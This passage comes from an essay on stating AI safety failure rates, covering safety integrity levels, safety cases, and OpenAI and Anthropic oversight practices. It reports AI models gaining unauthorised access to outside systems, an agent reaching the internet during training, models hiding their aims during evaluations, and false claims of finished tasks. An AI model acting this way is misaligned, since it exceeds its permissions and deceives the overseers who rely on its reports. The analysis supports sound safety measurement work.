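| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |

The low-demand column applies if the plant needs the function no more than once a year, and the hourly column applies if it needs the function more often or all the time.

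Engineers choose the level by starting from how often the harm can be tolerated. Suppose a boiler's pressure would become dangerous once every five years, and its owner will tolerate one explosion in 10,000 years. The valve may then fail in at most one emergency in 2,000, so it needs SIL 3. If the pressure became dangerous 20 times a year and the valve still failed once in 2,000 times, the boiler would explode about once a century. At that frequency of emergencies, the engineers would also have to use the hourly column.

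The standard doesn't require anyone to establish all this by testing. Its numerical targets work best for hardware that wears out at random. For software, it mainly prescribes development methods, which get stricter as the level rises. An annex describes how statistical tests can support a failure rate for software, but only if the test inputs have the same distribution as the demands in service, the tests are independent, and there is an adequate way to detect failures.

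A failure rate below one in 10,000 conversations therefore wouldn't justify a company calling its assistant "SIL 4". That threshold comes from the low-demand column, which covers a function that someone needs once a year or less. This assistant has 36.5 billion conversations a year, so one failure in 10,000 would mean 10,000 failures a day.

AI developers have not agreed on what failure rate is acceptable for each kind of harm. Dong and colleagues suggest borrowing principles that regulators already use, such as requiring a system with AI to be at least as safe overall as the system or person it replaces. The new assistant meets that standard for reminders but probably not for hospital attacks, because the old model was less capable of hacking.

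### How AI developers argue that a system is safe enough

Several developers now want to present their evidence as a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy "in a given context". A full description of the context would include the input distribution. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes "safe enough" to mean that the system poses no unacceptable risk, so someone still has to decide which risks are acceptable.

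In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally this documentation would be a safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star". It acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is hard, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

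Under OpenAI's guidelines, as 卜 describes them in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a second team member looks for holes in the case and writes a dissenting report, and any senior reviewer can veto the run. Training stops automatically if nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time. OpenAI must also be ready to pause every affected run as soon as a new finding, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the case.

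None of these rules sets an acceptable failure rate or specifies an input distribution. The guidelines do call for monitoring with high recall, meaning it catches most misbehaviour of known kinds. But recall is also a rate that depends on which examples of misbehaviour the testers use.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, covers a model from research through internal use to public release. The inputs change at each stage. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) explains that models used by employees can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code, and that public release adds users who want the model to do harm. OpenAI reviews both the model and its safeguards before moving to the next stage, and relies less on isolation and more on the model's own alignment as access widens.

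One of the tests before internal use has specified inputs, which are recorded tasks from OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Other figures in the November account are response times. OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, which limits how long a violation lasts but not how often one happens. The duration also depends on how soon someone gives the order. When an agent in training got limited internet access on 20 September, OpenAI's monitoring detected it within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job ran for another two and a half hours.

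In separate work on long-running models, OpenAI replayed a small set of internal cases in which a model had misbehaved. New safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. Reporting the severity of the misses is good practice. But because these cases were selected failures, the result shows progress on known problems, as a score on difficult prompts does. It doesn't show how often the safeguards will miss something in new work.

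Lehane (2026) writes in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI requires its most capable model to pass an alignment evaluation before wider internal use. Lehane calls on governments to agree on "shared safety bars", but doesn't say what result counts as a pass.

### Anthropic's "low" rating

Pogorelec reports that Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Claude Mythos 5.2 as low. The rating has no stated input distribution, and the 3.1% from the sandbox tests applies only to test scenarios.

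Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, gives the reasoning behind the company's recent ratings. Its claims are qualitative, such as "Expected harm from known misalignment is low". The report separates internal from external use and reversible from irreversible threats, and a release decision needs both distinctions. But it doesn't give a number for "low".

Anthropic has applied the rating to later models too. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 keeps the rating at low and refers to the August report for the reasons. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, says the equivalent part of the Mythos 5.2 card is given "as a delta", meaning a change from an earlier assessment. Relying on an earlier assessment saves work but assumes the old argument still holds for the new model.

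Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on behalf of METR, an independent evaluator, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They call their review relatively lightweight. They based it only on the internal version of the report, so they could check Anthropic's reasoning but not repeat its measurements. Anthropic had the right to veto publication and made no redactions.

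Anthropic was much more precise about which records it searched for security incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed the model could have reached the internet. The scan found three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. It missed some transcripts, and a fourth case was among them. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no other cases as serious.

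Converted to rates, these counts give one incident per 47,000 transcripts for the first search and one per 120 million for the last. The rate from the last search is about 2,600 times lower, although Claude had behaved no better. Most of the added transcripts came from other kinds of work, where such an incident may have been much less likely. Anthropic described both searches and the gap in the first, so a reader can see why neither rate predicts what would happen in the next cybersecurity test with a live connection.

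### Whether numbers help

One objection to basing releases on numbers is that people trust a precise figure more than its assumptions justify. NASA's managers put the chance of losing a space shuttle at about one in 100,000 per flight. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the 1986 Challenger accident, found that working engineers thought it was closer to one in 100. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

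The hospital calculation is open to the same objection. It assumes that one in 1,000 sets of instructions leads to an attack, and nobody has good data on that. A company that wanted to release the model to everyone without a filter could change that guess to one in 100,000 and get a result of one attack in about 270 years, which is well within the limit.

But a company that calls the risk "low" has made the same guesses about how many attackers there are, how often they succeed and what they do next, without stating them. Feynman could challenge the shuttle managers' figure because they had stated it. He pointed out that it implied a shuttle could fly every day for 300 years with only one loss.

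Risk ratings given in words also make changes hard to interpret. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low", because recent incidents had made Anthropic less certain. A reader can't tell whether the estimated risk doubled or rose a hundredfold.

They can also hide assumptions about how evidence combines. The August report calls unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment "very unlikely", based on four arguments that each support only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together, the arguments can justify the stronger conclusion only if they don't all fail for the same reason. A model that hid its aims during tests could undermine both the current alignment assessment and the lessons from earlier models. Anthropic lists evaluation awareness among the report's limitations, but without numbers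 a reader can't work out how much it would weaken the conclusion.

The case for numbers is strong wherever a company can sample inputs or count attempts. OpenAI writes, "We cannot claim progress in alignment without being able to measure it." The case is weaker for unknown misalignment, because nobody knows which inputs to sample and any single figure would be a guess. Even then, a rough range would be more useful than a word such as "low", as long as the developer says that the range comes from judgement. Setting the acceptable limit before testing makes it harder to adjust the guesses to fit the result. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), which borrows from aviation and nuclear power, recommends doing risk management work before the final training run.

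### Stating a rate

Published figures can be hard to interpret even when a developer gives a lot of detail. cheema complains that confusing wording and incomplete results make it unclear how common evaluation awareness was in Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2. Anyone who publishes a violation rate should state:

- the version of the system, including its standing instructions, tools and filters;
- the rule, in enough detail to settle borderline cases;
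- the judge, with the share of violations it misses and of acceptable answers it wrongly flags;
- the source of the inputs and their dates;
- the inputs that the tester left out;
- the number of attempts per input, and whether one failure among them counts;
- the sample size, counting different inputs separately from repeated answers;
- the confidence bound, and any uncertainty it ignores;
- the changes that would void the result.

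Take the claim "Our assistant is 99.9% safe." It doesn't name a rule, so a reader may take it to cover everything from rudeness to weapons. It also doesn't say whether the remaining 0.1% refers to users, conversations or difficult prompts. Suppose the company's records show that the figure came from an automated judge, which flagged 20 answers out of 20,000 for claiming to have finished a task that the assistant hadn't finished. The company could then write:

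> Version 4.2 of the assistant, with its standard instructions, tools and filters, falsely claims to have completed a task in about 0.08% of responses (95% interval 0.04% to 0.13%). In November 2026, the company generated one response to each of 20,000 different conversation openings, picked at random from October's traffic, excluding business accounts and conversations with attached files. An automated judge flagged 20 responses, and human reviewers confirmed 14 of them. In a separate check, the judge caught 90 of 100 known violations, so the estimate is adjusted for a 10% miss rate. The interval doesn't include uncertainty about that miss rate. The result doesn't cover deliberate attacks. It no longer applies if the company changes the model, its instructions, its tools or its filters, or if people start using the assistant for substantially different tasks.

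A customer whose requests resemble October's can multiply 0.08% by its number of responses to estimate how many false claims it will get. A customer that plans to use the assistant mainly on attached files can tell that it needs a different test.
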